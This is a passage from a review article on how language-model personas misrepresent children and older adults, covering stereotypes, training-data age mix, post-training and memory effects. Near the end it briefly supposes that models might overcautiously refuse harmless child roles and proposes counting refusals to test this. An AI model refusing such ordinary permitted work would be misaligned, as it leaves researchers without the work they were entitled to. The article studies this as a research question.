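| 90 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

GPT-4o used more words for ability when describing a 90-year-old than when describing a 30-year-old, but it mostly left ambition out of the older person's description. That omission may be partly accurate for retired people, and the scoring is rather harsh on them. One of Hong and Choi's examples of a low-competence sentence is that many older people "have learned not to take themselves too seriously", which most people would not call incompetence. Hong and Choi had no personality data from real people of each age, so they could show that the descriptions resemble a stereotype but not how inaccurate they are.

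Hong and Choi also measured how similar the descriptions were, using the cosine between their vectors. The averages for ages 70, 80 and 90 had cosines of 0.73 to 0.90 with one another, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 for ages 30, 40 and 50. So GPT-4o wrote nearly the same thing about a 70-year-old and a 90-year-old, but something different about a 50-year-old, which is the reverse of what Chu and colleagues reported.

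Hong and Choi asked for one typical person each time rather than a varied group, so this sameness is not quite flattening. Many answers also opened or closed with a reminder that personality varies widely at any age, but the analysis left out first and last sentences and so excluded these reminders.

Hong and Choi (2026), in *A comparative study of age-related stereotypes*, repeated the exercise in November 2025 with GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model. Both models again described people over 60 as warmer but less competent than younger people, and gave them fewer ambitions and goals. GPT-4o called older people "accepting" and "tolerant" but also "cautious" and "vulnerable". DeepSeek's descriptions varied more and portrayed older people as less sociable, using words such as "quiet".

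Chu and colleagues' simulated town also used a DeepSeek model, though possibly a different version. A lack of stereotypes in the model therefore seems unlikely to explain why the town's elderly agents lacked signs of age.

### Guessing from age alone

Dewan and colleagues studied what a model does when age is the only clue. From a standard set of questions for detecting bias, they focused on 824 that don't contain enough information to answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell. In one, an interviewer talks to a pensioner and a high schooler about keeping up with technology, and the question is which of them is up to date.

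GPT-3.5 answered each question ten times, and the researchers analysed one answer per question, where possible the most typical. In 411 of the 824, it relied on an assumption about age:

| Subject of the assumption | Answers | Of these, negative about older people |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with technology | 175 | 105 |
| Memory and mental decline | 104 | 61 |
| Dislike of change | 73 | 41 |
| Jobs | 56 | 0 |

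GPT-3.5 assumed that older adults were in physical decline in its answers to all 14 questions on hearing and mobility. Its assumptions about jobs were milder. When asked whether a 28-year-old or a 62-year-old worked in tech, it described the younger person as a software engineer and the older one as a human resources manager.

Someone who had to bet on the pensioner or the high schooler would sensibly choose the high schooler. But GPT-3.5 stated this guess as fact and added details, including that the pensioner relied on grandchildren for help. This does little harm in a single answer, but in a simulated population it gives everyone a trait that only most people have.

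GPT-3.5 could also write the traditional views that Chu and colleagues found lacking, at least when the question raised the subject. Given a question that described a granddaughter and grandparent debating same-sex marriage, it wrote a conversation in which the grandparent says, "I come from a generation where traditional values were heavily emphasized".

In a quick check, Dewan and colleagues found that about 17% of GPT-4's answers were biased, down from 49%. Counting biased answers misses some of the problem, though. In 22 cases, GPT-3.5 declined to choose but still mentioned a stereotype, for example that older adults may find it harder to keep up with change.

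### Flattening

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open-weight models answer questions as members of 16 groups, including Baby Boomers (then 59 to 77), Millennials (27 to 42) and Generation Z (18 to 26). Each gave 100 answers per question. The questions covered what life is like for that group in America and, for the age groups, views on immigration and criminal justice.

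Wang and colleagues compared the personas with 3,200 people. Some belonged to the group in question, and others were asked to answer as if they did. The researchers could then check whether a persona sounded more like a Baby Boomer or like a younger person imitating one.

On the political questions, Generation Z personas were significantly closer to the imitations in 27 of 48 comparisons. Wang and colleagues don't list Baby Boomers among the groups most affected, so their study gives little reason to think older personas are especially likely to sound like outsiders' impressions. However, only 4 of the 100 Baby Boomers who spoke for their own group were 75 or over.

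Flattening was much more general, with personas' answers varying less than people's for nearly every group, model and measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers to a question into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made it start writing nonsense, but its answers still varied less than people's on every measure that reflects meaning. Wang and colleagues tested higher temperatures only with personas defined by race and gender, but there is no obvious reason why age would be different.

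Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the likelier answer and so discourages variety. This is only partly convincing. Suppose that 30% of the relevant text says yes, and the model gives yes a probability of q. Its average penalty in training is

loss = −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.3. A model that almost never says yes (q = 0.01) has a loss of 1.39. Pretraining therefore rewards the right mixture of answers if the text contains it and the model can tell which group is speaking. The model often can't tell, as Wang and colleagues point out, because online text seldom states who wrote it. When a text does mention someone's identity, the author may well be from outside that group.

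Whatever its cause, flattening could produce both of the failures that older personas show. Imagine a model that gives every persona the majority answer for its age group, and two traits that are each 20 points more common among older people:

| | Real younger people | Real older people | Younger personas | Older personas | Age-gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A | 10% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
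| Trait B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 5 |

The model follows the same rule for both traits, yet it ignores age completely on trait A and exaggerates the age difference fivefold on trait B. Real models are seldom this extreme, and none of these studies tests the explanation on age. Still, a developer who sees both errors need not look for two separate faults.

Personas can also overemphasize the identity they are given. For *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) had 126 Americans describe themselves, then had three models write as people with matching characteristics. The study is about race, and the personas overused words such as "heritage" and "resilience". But its lists of each group's most distinctive words suggest they may overemphasize age too. "Old" is on the personas' lists for five of the six racial groups and on none of the people's lists. Presumably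 the personas often introduced themselves by age, for example as a 32-year-old, which few people do when asked to describe their average day.

### Young until told otherwise

The clearest evidence that one model can both overlook older people and stereotype them comes from model-written fiction. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B write 500-word stories on 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking and making friends. Each story was "for" an older adult, a younger adult or simply a person. Each model wrote three stories for every combination of subject and person, for a total of 594.

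The median age of the main character was 30 when the prompt said only "a person", 23 for "a younger adult" and 72 for "an older adult". Of the 198 characters whose age was left unspecified, 6% were between 40 and 59, and 15 were 60 or over, all 15 written by Gemini. The default adult in these stories is therefore young, and an elderly agent that reverted to this default should resemble a 30-year-old more than a 50-year-old.

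When the prompt specified an older adult, loss, routine and trouble with gadgets became common in the stories. In one, a refrigerator announced, "I have locked the protein drawer for your protection". A younger character helped the protagonist in about 55% of the stories, and someone of the same age in only 8%. Even cheerful stories often presented competence as surprising, as in the line about Margaret that gave the paper its title. Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur.

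The plots were less patronising than these details suggest. Older protagonists solved their main problem themselves in 46% of stories and younger ones in 57%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Most of the ages are estimates by another model, Claude Opus 5.5, because only 24% of the unspecified stories stated one. The median age was also 30 in the stories that did, which is reassuring. The ambiguity of the word "for" is a bigger problem. A story "for" an older adult might be meant for an older reader, which could account for some of the kindly grandchildren explaining apps. Sojib and colleagues also had no human-written stories for comparison, so they can't show whether a human author would have done better.

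### Task, prompt or model

Age is the only fact in Hong and Choi's prompt, so whatever the model writes has to come from its associations with that age. The prompts for the stories also include a subject, such as online banking. In Chu and colleagues' town, age was at most a small part of the prompt, and choosing between the diner and the chicken shop didn't require an opinion on modern technology. Stereotypes are plentiful in the first two cases and apparently rare in the third. This suggests that a model's associations with old age affect its output mainly when age takes up much of the prompt or when the subject evokes them. This is an inference from separate studies with different models, none of which deliberately varied either factor.

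Results from attitude questionnaires also suggest that the task affects how models portray older people. Cheng and Vinge (2025), in *Geriatric Attitude of ChatGPT4.o and Its Evaluation by Social Workers*, asked GPT-4o how far it agreed with statements such as "Most old people are pleasant to be with". It averaged 4.2 out of 5 on the positive statements, higher than medical students and doctors in earlier studies. Zhang, Ren and Song (2024), in *Age-Related Value Orientations in Large Language Models*, found that six earlier models expressed less hostility towards older people than humans do, and about as much well-meaning ageism, which treats older people as needing protection. These models rated older people high in both competence and warmth, contrary to what Hong and Choi found in free descriptions. A model that gives positive answers about older people on a questionnaire may therefore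 still portray them as timid.

Wording also matters, because "older adult", "Baby Boomer" and "75-year-old" may not produce the same persona. In Li and colleagues' loneliness study, changing the wording reversed the age gap for one model. Stereotypes of age can also differ by gender. According to Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025), ChatGPT made hypothetical women younger and less experienced than men when it wrote their résumés, and rated older men higher even when it started from the same information. Combining results for men and women could therefore hide differences between stereotypes of older men and older women.

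The choice of model affects how strong the stereotypes are, since they were weaker in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. Training a model to avoid offence may not remove them. Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias*, describe a double standard in which chatbots are visibly careful about gender but often much less so about age, particularly old age. But the choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because the same three models wrote young characters by default and stereotyped older ones when asked for them.

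An experiment could separate these influences. Several models would play the same set of 75-year-olds in a self-description, a questionnaire and a simulated week, with the age given as a number in some runs and as a label in others. Researchers would count the same traits each time and compare the counts with those from real people. If the task matters most, every model should produce more worries about health and technology in the self-descriptions than in the simulated week. The simulated week would also need a run with the age deleted from each description, to test whether the stated age affects the agents' behavior at all.

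## Training text written mostly by adults

Chu and colleagues attribute both failures, the adult-like child and the middle-aged pensioners, to training text "dominated by internet users aged roughly 18–45". This explanation requires that people in that age range wrote most of the text, and that the shortage of text by everyone else causes the personas to fail. The evidence for the first claim is patchy, and the evidence for the second is mostly indirect.

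### Who wrote the text

Companies seldom publish exactly what their models learn from, but the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is known. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), 60% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 22% from a collection called WebText2, 8% from each of two sets of books, and 3% from Wikipedia.

Common Crawl now holds over 300 billion pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists blogspot.com, wikipedia.org, ebay.com, europa.eu and fandom.com among its most frequent sites. Bloggers, eBay sellers and EU officials may differ widely in age, and their pages rarely include their ages.

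Reddit users helped select the text in WebText2, but they did not necessarily write it. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) describes a public copy of the original WebText, which collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. Reddit's users are fairly young, so young adults probably had a large influence on which pages were included, but the pages they chose could still be by older writers, such as an essay by a retired judge.

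Books and news must be written almost entirely by adults, and many journalists and novelists are over 45, so Chu and colleagues' upper limit looks too low for those sources. An author's age is hard to define for Wikipedia, since many people edit the same article.

The lower limit of 18 also looks doubtful for some large sites. *Reviews Matter* (2018) examined Fanfiction.net, where people publish stories about characters such as Harry Potter. It analysed 154,451 authors using ages from their profiles, leaving out those whose stated age would have put them under 10 when they wrote. The site held about 61.5 billion words of stories, while the copy of Wikipedia examined in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) has 4.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

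The researchers considered 10-year-olds plausible authors, but their cut-off doesn't show how many authors were under 18. The size of the site also doesn't show that any particular model was trained on it.

Thousands of teenagers had published posts on blogger.com, the service behind blogspot.com, by August 2004. The Blog Authorship Corpus, which *Text2Gender* (2023) describes, contains posts by 19,320 of the service's bloggers, of whom 8,240 were aged 13 to 17, 8,086 were 23 to 27, and 2,994 were 33 to 47. The corpus has nobody aged 18 to 22 or over 47, and equal numbers of men and women in each group, so its compilers evidently picked the groups and the proportions don't describe bloggers in general.

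Teenagers who posted online in 2004 are now in their thirties, so a model that learned to sound 16 from their posts may have learned how 16-year-olds sounded then.

Properly measuring how much training text adults wrote would require an audit of the text itself. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* audits six widely used training collections for American English, which is practical partly because spellings such as "color" identify it. Age has no comparable marker, and although a program could guess it from the writing, Stewart and colleagues found that models often mistook transcripts of 8- to 11-year-olds for the speech of teenagers or adults, so the guesses would probably misclassify some children as older.

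*AboutMe* (2024) pairs the "about" page of a website with another page from the same site, using 24 snapshots of Common Crawl. Some people mention their age or retirement on their "about" pages, so these pages would give a sample of authors with known ages, though only of people who run websites.

### Children and older adults are missing in different ways

Text from young children is almost certainly scarce. A 4-year-old can't write, and a 7-year-old writes a few sentences at a time, usually on paper. Children of that age talk a lot, but hardly anyone transcribes what they say. Even the CHILDES archive has so few conversations with children over 5 that Liu and Fourtassi stopped at that age.

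Even less writing by children reaches the web. American privacy law requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, and many services ban them. Common Crawl doesn't collect pages that require a login, so it misses school platforms and private messages.

Developers then filter the remaining text. For GPT-3, OpenAI reduced 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, or a little over 1%. Such filters remove duplicates and stray code, but also text that looks poorly written, which could easily include a 7-year-old's misspelled story.

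Older adults write plenty, but their text often isn't labeled with their age. A 72-year-old economist's column about interest rates reads much like a 40-year-old's, so a model can learn from it without learning anything about 72-year-olds. The text that does mention old age includes care-home brochures, health advice and grandchildren's anecdotes about their grandparents, much of it written by younger people.

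Older people write as older people on some forums, such as Reddit's AskOldPeople. For *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) took 15,500 answers from that forum, each no longer than 75 words. The answers total at most 1.2 million words, about the length of a dozen novels. The forum defines "old" as born in or before 1980, so its youngest members were about 42 when the latest of these answers was posted.

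### One shortage, two errors

A small model shows how the same skewed text could produce both an older persona that ignores its age and one that is a caricature. Suppose that a 75-year-old persona draws on three kinds of text, and that the trait in question is complaining about new technology. All the numbers are invented:

| Kind of text | Share of training text | How often someone complains about technology |
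|---|---|---|
| By older people, recognisable as theirs | 1% | 20% |
| About older people, by others | 4% | 70% |
| General | 95% | 5% |

Suppose too that 20% is the true rate among older people and 5% the true rate among younger ones. A prompt that mentions old age makes the first two kinds of text more relevant. If it multiplies their weight by k, then

rate = (k × 1 × 20% + k × 4 × 70% + 95 × 5%) / (k × 1 + k × 4 + 95)

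In Chu and colleagues' town, the prompt for planning a day was about 7,100 characters long and mostly covered energy, money, places and rules. Age was a tiny part of it, so k might be 2. The persona would then complain 10% of the time, half as often as real older people. If the prompt is "describe yourself as a 75-year-old", k might be 100, and the rate would rise to 51%. With younger personas at the correct 5%, the age-gap ratio would be about 0.3 in the town and 3.1 in the self-description.

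At an intermediate k of about 7, the persona complains at the right rate. But three-quarters of its complaints would come from what other people write about older people, so the match would be a coincidence and might not hold for other traits.

If a developer finds ten times as much text by older people, its share rises to 10% and the share of general text falls to 86%. The self-description improves a lot, from 51% to 33%. The persona in the town barely changes, from 10% to 12%, because its prompt hardly draws on text about age. If the model is roughly right, better data should help more with caricatures than with personas that don't stay consistent with their assigned age.

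For a 7-year-old, the first row is close to zero. The model can then build the persona only from general text, which reflects adult habits such as wanting coffee when tired, and from adults' ideas of how children talk.

Real models can combine what they have learned rather than simply average documents, for example by applying a textbook account of child development to a new situation. They can also fail to use correct information they have learned. In Li and colleagues' loneliness study, GPT-5.6 Terra could estimate the correct figures but did not use them in its personas, so more training text about older people's loneliness might not have helped.

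### Whose opinions models match

If young and middle-aged adults wrote most of the text, a model with no persona should give their opinions more often than those of older people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with American survey respondents on 1,498 questions. They recorded the probability that a model gave each answer and scored its match with an age group as

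match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers. W is how far, on average, the model's answers would have to move along the scale to turn into the group's. A perfect match scores 1. These are the results for four of the models, two of them base models and two that OpenAI had post-trained:

| Age group | davinci (base) | j1-jumbo (base) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
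| 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.818 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| 30–49 | 0.791 | 0.814 | 0.715 | 0.702 |
| 50–64 | 0.785 | 0.809 | 0.711 | 0.696 |
| 65+ | 0.770 | 0.792 | 0.707 | 0.698 |

All four base models in the study, from two companies, matched people under 30 best and people over 65 worst. The gap was 0.024 to 0.028, about as large as the gap between the political groups that davinci matched best and worst. Most of the drop comes after 65. People aged 50 to 64 were at most 0.010 behind the youngest group, which fits poorly with a cut-off at 45.

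The models are old, but the base models help separate the effect of the training text from that of the people who rate answers in post-training. Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early post-trained model, reported almost no raters over 65, and they suggest a link with the poor match for that age group. But the base models were trained without raters, and their age gap was clearer. In text-davinci-003, the gap nearly disappeared only because the match got worse for everyone, and most of all for the young. That model typically put over 99% of its probability on a single answer, while no age group's answers are that uniform.

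So raters can't explain the gap in base models, but they may still matter in other ways. Raters are paid adults, who may well prefer the more articulate of two answers from a supposed 7-year-old. The InstructGPT raters were a small, early group, and the makers of today's models may use very different people.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* raises a more serious doubt about the survey scores. It tested 43 models on an American census survey and found that they tended to favour answers in certain positions or with certain labels, such as "A". When the answers were put in random order, the models' responses moved towards chance, whatever their size or training data.

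A model that answers at random can seem to match younger people better than older people. Suppose that younger people split 50–50 on a yes-or-no question and older people split 80–20. Random answers would match the younger group perfectly and score 0.7 with the older group, even if the training text included nothing by anyone under 30. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the answer options shuffled and got largely the same pattern across groups. This makes a simple preference for "A" an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out random answering.

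Later work used the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. For *The Generation Gap* (2024), Liu, Maturi and colleagues put its questions to six models, including GPT-3.5, wording each question eight ways. For each of 13 topics, they ranked six age groups by how close each group's average answers were to the model's. The models' answers were generally closer to those of younger Americans, except on some topics, such as happiness. The tilt toward younger people was less clear in Ethiopia and Nigeria.

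Asking ChatGPT to answer as an American in a given age range brought its answers no closer to those of real people that age on 8 of the 13 topics. It did better on some individual questions, such as how often people get their news from the radio.

Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. A model can be closest to the 18-to-24 group and still be far from all six groups, as Liu and colleagues found for some questions. They suspect that training on human preferences pushes models to extremes.

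A model's values can match young people's even if young people did not write its training text. Younger Americans are on average less religious and more liberal than older ones, so if training makes a model secular and liberal for any reason, its values will look more like those of younger people.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) shows how hard these influences are to separate. In the study, three models predicted individual people's answers to two survey questions. On one question, all three made their largest errors for people aged 56 and over. On the other, the clearest pattern was that every model made larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats. After adjustment for other characteristics, party was the only characteristic linked to larger errors in all three models.

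### Errors that move around

*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) found that models were strongly biased on each topic and varied too little, but the direction of the bias changed more or less at random from one topic to the next. A fixed skew in the training text should instead hurt the same age groups consistently.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, reproduced that study and added newer models. They divided people into as many as 687 groups by age, sex, country and other characteristics, and had models answer for each group on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. They scored accuracy, the amount of variation between groups, and structure, meaning whether the groups that resemble each other in the survey also do so in the models' answers.

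Median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, but median structure was 0.06. In 157 of 164 tests, giving every group the survey's average answer would have been at least as accurate as using the model. The models' answers differed between some groups, but usually not between the groups that differed in the survey.

Age was still one of the harder characteristics. An overall score from 0 to 1, combining the three measures, typically differed by 0.287 between the best and worst age groups, compared with 0.054 between men and women. A lopsided age mix in the training text might explain why the gap is larger for age, while a general weakness of models would not obviously do so. But the larger gap could also arise because age groups differ more than the sexes do in work, marriage and much else.

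The changes from topic to topic are consistent with the data explanation, because the skew itself could vary by subject. Retired people, for example, may have written much of the text about pensions and very little of the text about video games. The data explanation has more difficulty accounting for why models presumably trained on much of the same web text misrepresent different groups on the same question. Post-training may be part of the reason, since the base models in Santurkar and colleagues' study were much more alike than the post-trained ones. Other possible causes, such as training for correct answers, don't depend on who wrote the text.

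### Changing the age mix

None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to train the same model several times on text that differs only in its authors' ages and then compare the personas. The closest approach is fine-tuning one model on text by different age groups.

Haller and colleagues trained a separate adapter for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for each of 11 groups, including teenagers, people over 30 and "old people". They used answers from Reddit forums where only members of the group are supposed to reply. They judged the results mostly by reading them. The teenage version gave ice hockey as its favourite sport, and the "old people" version gave bowling.

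The summary table is not very reliable. It lists the old version as opposing stricter gun laws, but the full answer printed beside it begins "Yes, because". The training prompts also named the forum, so a model could have mentioned bowling because it already associated it with the words "old people", rather than because of anything an older person had written.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison with real people. The researchers used adapters from the same project on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and had each version answer 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times. With the adapters, the model's answers were closer to the survey results than the unmodified model's for all ten groups tested, and closer than those produced with a persona prompt for eight of them.

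Text by members of a group therefore seems to help, as the data explanation predicts. But the match for older people was still among the weaker ones. Williams and colleagues think this may be because few older people write on Reddit. They left out teenagers because the survey covers only adults.

The improvement might also have little to do with age, since any batch of blunt, opinionated Reddit answers could make a polite assistant respond more like a person. Williams and colleagues compared each adapter with its own group. Scoring the "old people" adapter against the survey answers of people in their thirties, and the thirties adapter against those of older people, would show whether the Reddit posters' ages matter. If both adapters fit both groups about equally well, the improvement came from training on Reddit answers in general, not from the posters' ages.

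Fine-tuning also leaves in place what the model learned from adult text in pretraining. The blog collection would allow a modest version of the full experiment, because it gives every author's age. Its bloggers wrote about 7,250 words each, so the oldest group supplies around 22 million words. That is enough to train only a very small model from scratch, but researchers could train several, keeping the amount of text and the subjects the same and changing the share written by teenagers. Each model would continue posts by teenagers and by people in their thirties that were not in its training data, once with the author's age in the prompt and once without. If the age mix matters, the models trained on more teenage writing should be better at continuing teenagers' posts, and the gap should be widest when the prompt gives the age.

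## Other causes: training for correct answers, unlimited memory and adult settings

A model trained on text by people of every age might still play a child badly, because post-training rewards correct answers, the whole prompt stays available to the model, and a simulated world may offer mostly things that adults do. Developers' rules on content about minors could also restrict some roles. These causes can coexist with a shortage of text by children and older people, but they would probably produce different failures.

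### Training for correct answers

A base model learns to predict people's mistakes along with everything else they write. One common method of post-training then rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. For a question with one right and one wrong answer, the ideal result of this training is

new odds of the right answer = old odds × e^(r / β)

Here r is the extra reward for the right answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model answers a question about false beliefs correctly 20% of the time when playing a 3-year-old and 80% of the time when playing a 5-year-old, and training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 20. If this carries over to role-play, the personas will answer correctly 83% and 99% of the time. Both become too capable, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to about 15.

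These numbers are invented, but researchers can test the explanation by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. The base models should match people better, especially on questions with a right answer. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, made this comparison with transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, including some on child development. Models from three families predicted the responses of 208,021 participants, and each prediction earned a penalty:

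penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the person's actual response)

If a child says that Maxi will look for his chocolate in the drawer, a model that gave this answer a 40% chance gets a penalty of 0.92, and one that gave it a 5% chance gets 3.00.

Base models did better than post-trained models in almost every comparison. The average effect was small (d = 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason) and was largest in reasoning and language tasks. It also grew from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The post-trained models' greater certainty can't fully explain the gap, because their top answers also matched people's less often.

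Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving facts such as the participant's age, gender and education. This hardly changed the predictions of either kind of model, even in the experiments on development. If post-training were all that kept a model from acting its age, the interview should have improved the base models' predictions. However, the transcripts also showed each participant's earlier responses, and a few of a child's answers may reveal more about her ability than her age does.

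*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in conversation. Seven pairs of base and post-trained models continued real dialogues as the human user. The post-trained models' own text was highly predictable to them and human text much less so, while both were about equally predictable to the base models. But the base models sometimes wrote replies that didn't belong in the conversation or strayed from what the user wanted.

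The most direct test would be to have a base model and its post-trained version play the same 7-year-old, but neither study did this. Most research on personas can't separate the effects of the two stages of training. *Emulate or Estimate* (2026) points out that the studies that found personas too alike mainly tested post-trained models.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) helps explain that sameness. It measured how far models' answers were from a requested mixture, with 0 as a perfect match. In three model families, the post-trained versions scored 0.15 to 0.34 higher (worse) than the base models. Further training on material other than instructions did no such harm. One base model scored 0.203, the version with that further training scored 0.168, and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540. Still, every base model failed when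 the mixture had five possible answers, so a simulated class might be too uniform even without post-training.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's knowledge is the obstacle. According to *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), models cannot "unknow" a method for solving a problem, so expert habits shape their reasoning even when they play a novice. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) argues that the same knowledge can produce realistic errors if the model's task is to predict what a pupil would do rather than act as one. Suppose a car travels somewhere at 30 km/h and returns by the same route at 60 km/h. A pupil asked for the car's average speed may average the two numbers and say 45 km/h, although the answer is 40. To predict this mistake, a model has to understand both the correct method and the pupil's.

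In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had trouble simulating pupils' wrong answers. Knowledge may allow a model to make realistic mistakes, but it doesn't ensure that the model makes the ones pupils would make.

Training for correctness can't explain scores that are too low, such as GPT-5.4's results on visual puzzles. It also does little to explain the coffee result, since there is no correct drink for a tired child. For older personas, a different effect of post-training may matter more. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) calls it the "Lake Wobegon Effect", after a fictional town where all the children are above average. It cites research in which model-written personas rarely mentioned hardship or bad experiences. This effect could be one reason the elderly agents in the marketing town seldom mentioned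 their health. But post-training doesn't make every older persona cheerful, because Mistral's were much lonelier than real older people.

### Memory without limits

People start to forget a list of numbers almost as soon as they hear it, while a model can consult the whole list for as long as it stays in the prompt. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models on ten memory tests. The people could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while all the models could repeat 20.

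Telling the models to imitate a human participant made no difference on this test, and reminding them that people have limited memory helped only a few. The researchers then let each model write up to four short notes and answer from the notes alone, which brought the digit scores much closer to people's. The models evidently already had the information that people forget, but needed to lose access to the list to reproduce that forgetting.

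This would explain why GPT-5.4's child personas got perfect memory scores, even though Shen and colleagues showed the sequences on separate web pages to keep models from reading them back. The model presumably still had a record of the earlier pages.

A prompt can also contain facts that the character never had. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes in which, for example, a character overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. The character doesn't speak Spanish, but the model does. Each scene had a twin with a different object and place, which made it possible to subtract lucky guesses:

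net use = share of replies naming the scene's own hidden fact − share naming the twin's

Across 11 open-weight models, net use of speech the character couldn't understand was 67 percentage points, and net use of speech it couldn't hear was 72. One character said it didn't understand a word, then mentioned the parking lot. Most models gave the right answer when asked, out of character, what the character could perceive.

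None of these characters was limited by age. But if a simulated family's prompt includes the parents' conversation about a mortgage, the 5-year-old persona may follow it as well as they do. However, five of the six proprietary models Zhang tested rarely used the hidden facts, so this isn't inevitable.

The persona's earlier replies also stay in the prompt, including any that were too clever for the character. In Xu and colleagues' subtraction tests, GPT-5.3-chat broke its pupil's profile in 88.3% of cases when the original lesson was replayed before the teacher's remark, and in 70.0% when it wrote new versions of the pupil's earlier replies. An early slip may make later ones more likely, although a new conversation could also differ in other ways.

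Limiting a model's memory doesn't necessarily make it behave more like a person. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), language models whose memory faded during training learned language better but predicted people's reading times worse. Memory capacity also grows during childhood, so a limit that suits a 7-year-old would be wrong for a teenager.

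Older people raise a different problem, because a text persona can describe slowness but doesn't think more slowly. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) changed models' internal activity to simulate patients with cognitive impairment. A simulated patient with memory loss was unsure what had happened, while one with slowed processing hesitated with phrases such as "I, uh". *LETGAMES* (2026) prompts a patient persona with moderate memory problems to remember one or two items out of three to five, and to treat the conversation so far as "fuzzy memory". Both projects simulate impairment rather than ordinary ageing, so giving these limits to every 75-year-old persona would create another caricature.

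Memory explains less about the marketing town, where even a child with a perfectly realistic memory could have asked for coffee.

### A town designed around adults

The town itself gave tired agents a reason to want coffee. One of its three places to eat was a coffee shop, and the designers put the shops along a central path so that agents would pass them often. Agents had to plan three meals a day to keep up their energy, but they sometimes counted a coffee alone as a meal. In one run, a husband suggested breakfast at the coffee shop, and his wife invited four more people.

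Chu and colleagues describe the town's locations as places to live, eat, shop, work and relax, and don't mention a school. If the child agent used the same long planning prompt as the others, its age was a small detail in that prompt. The model may have chosen coffee because it was available to tired agents in the town, rather than because the model knew too little about children, though this is only an inference.

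There is also evidence against the adult setting as a cause. Agents sometimes wanted things the town didn't have, including a smoothie and dinner at a bistro. The child could therefore have asked for juice or for its mother, even though the town had neither.

Zhang's experiments show that the surrounding prompt can have a large effect. Changing only the layout of the scene information raised Gemma-4-31B's net use of unheard speech from 0 to 62 points, and changing only the character description raised Qwen3.8-27B's from 9 to 68. A model's success at playing a 7-year-old in one program may therefore be weak evidence of how well it will do in another.

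The setting may have affected the elderly agents too. The paper describes only one set of energy rules, so walking across town presumably tired an 80-year-old no more than a 25-year-old.

To test this explanation, researchers could replace the coffee shop, wages and jobs with a playground, pocket money and school, and leave the child's description unchanged. If the persona then behaved like a child, the original town was at least part of the cause. But an adult setting can't explain why personas do too well on school tests, which are written for children.

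### Rules on portraying minors

Developers restrict some portrayals of children for good reason, which could make certain personas unavailable. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits sexualising anyone under 18, including in fiction and roleplay. It also prohibits facilitating the grooming of minors, "including generating content designed to impersonate a minor". The policy has no general ban on playing a child.

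Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* adds that the company trains its models to refuse requests that sexualise or endanger minors. OpenAI has reported attempts to coax ChatGPT into sexual roleplay and stories involving minors. Its principles for under-18s, which include a commitment to "treat teens like teens", cover how a model should respond to teenage users rather than how it should play a teenager.

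A model might also become cautious about harmless child roles. This is worth checking in tests of grooming or romantic attachment, where a realistic child persona comes close to prohibited content. One way is to ask personas aged 7 and 37 the same harmless questions and count the refusals. The policies aren't evidence that models refuse ordinary roles, and Claude has played a preschooler and teenagers in published research.

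Refusal also doesn't match the failures that researchers have reported. If a model declined to play a 7-year-old, there would be no portrayal to assess, but the child in the marketing town took part and asked for coffee. That town ran on DeepSeek-V3, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies did not apply to it. Rules about minors also don't explain how models portray older adults.

### Recognising an age and acting it

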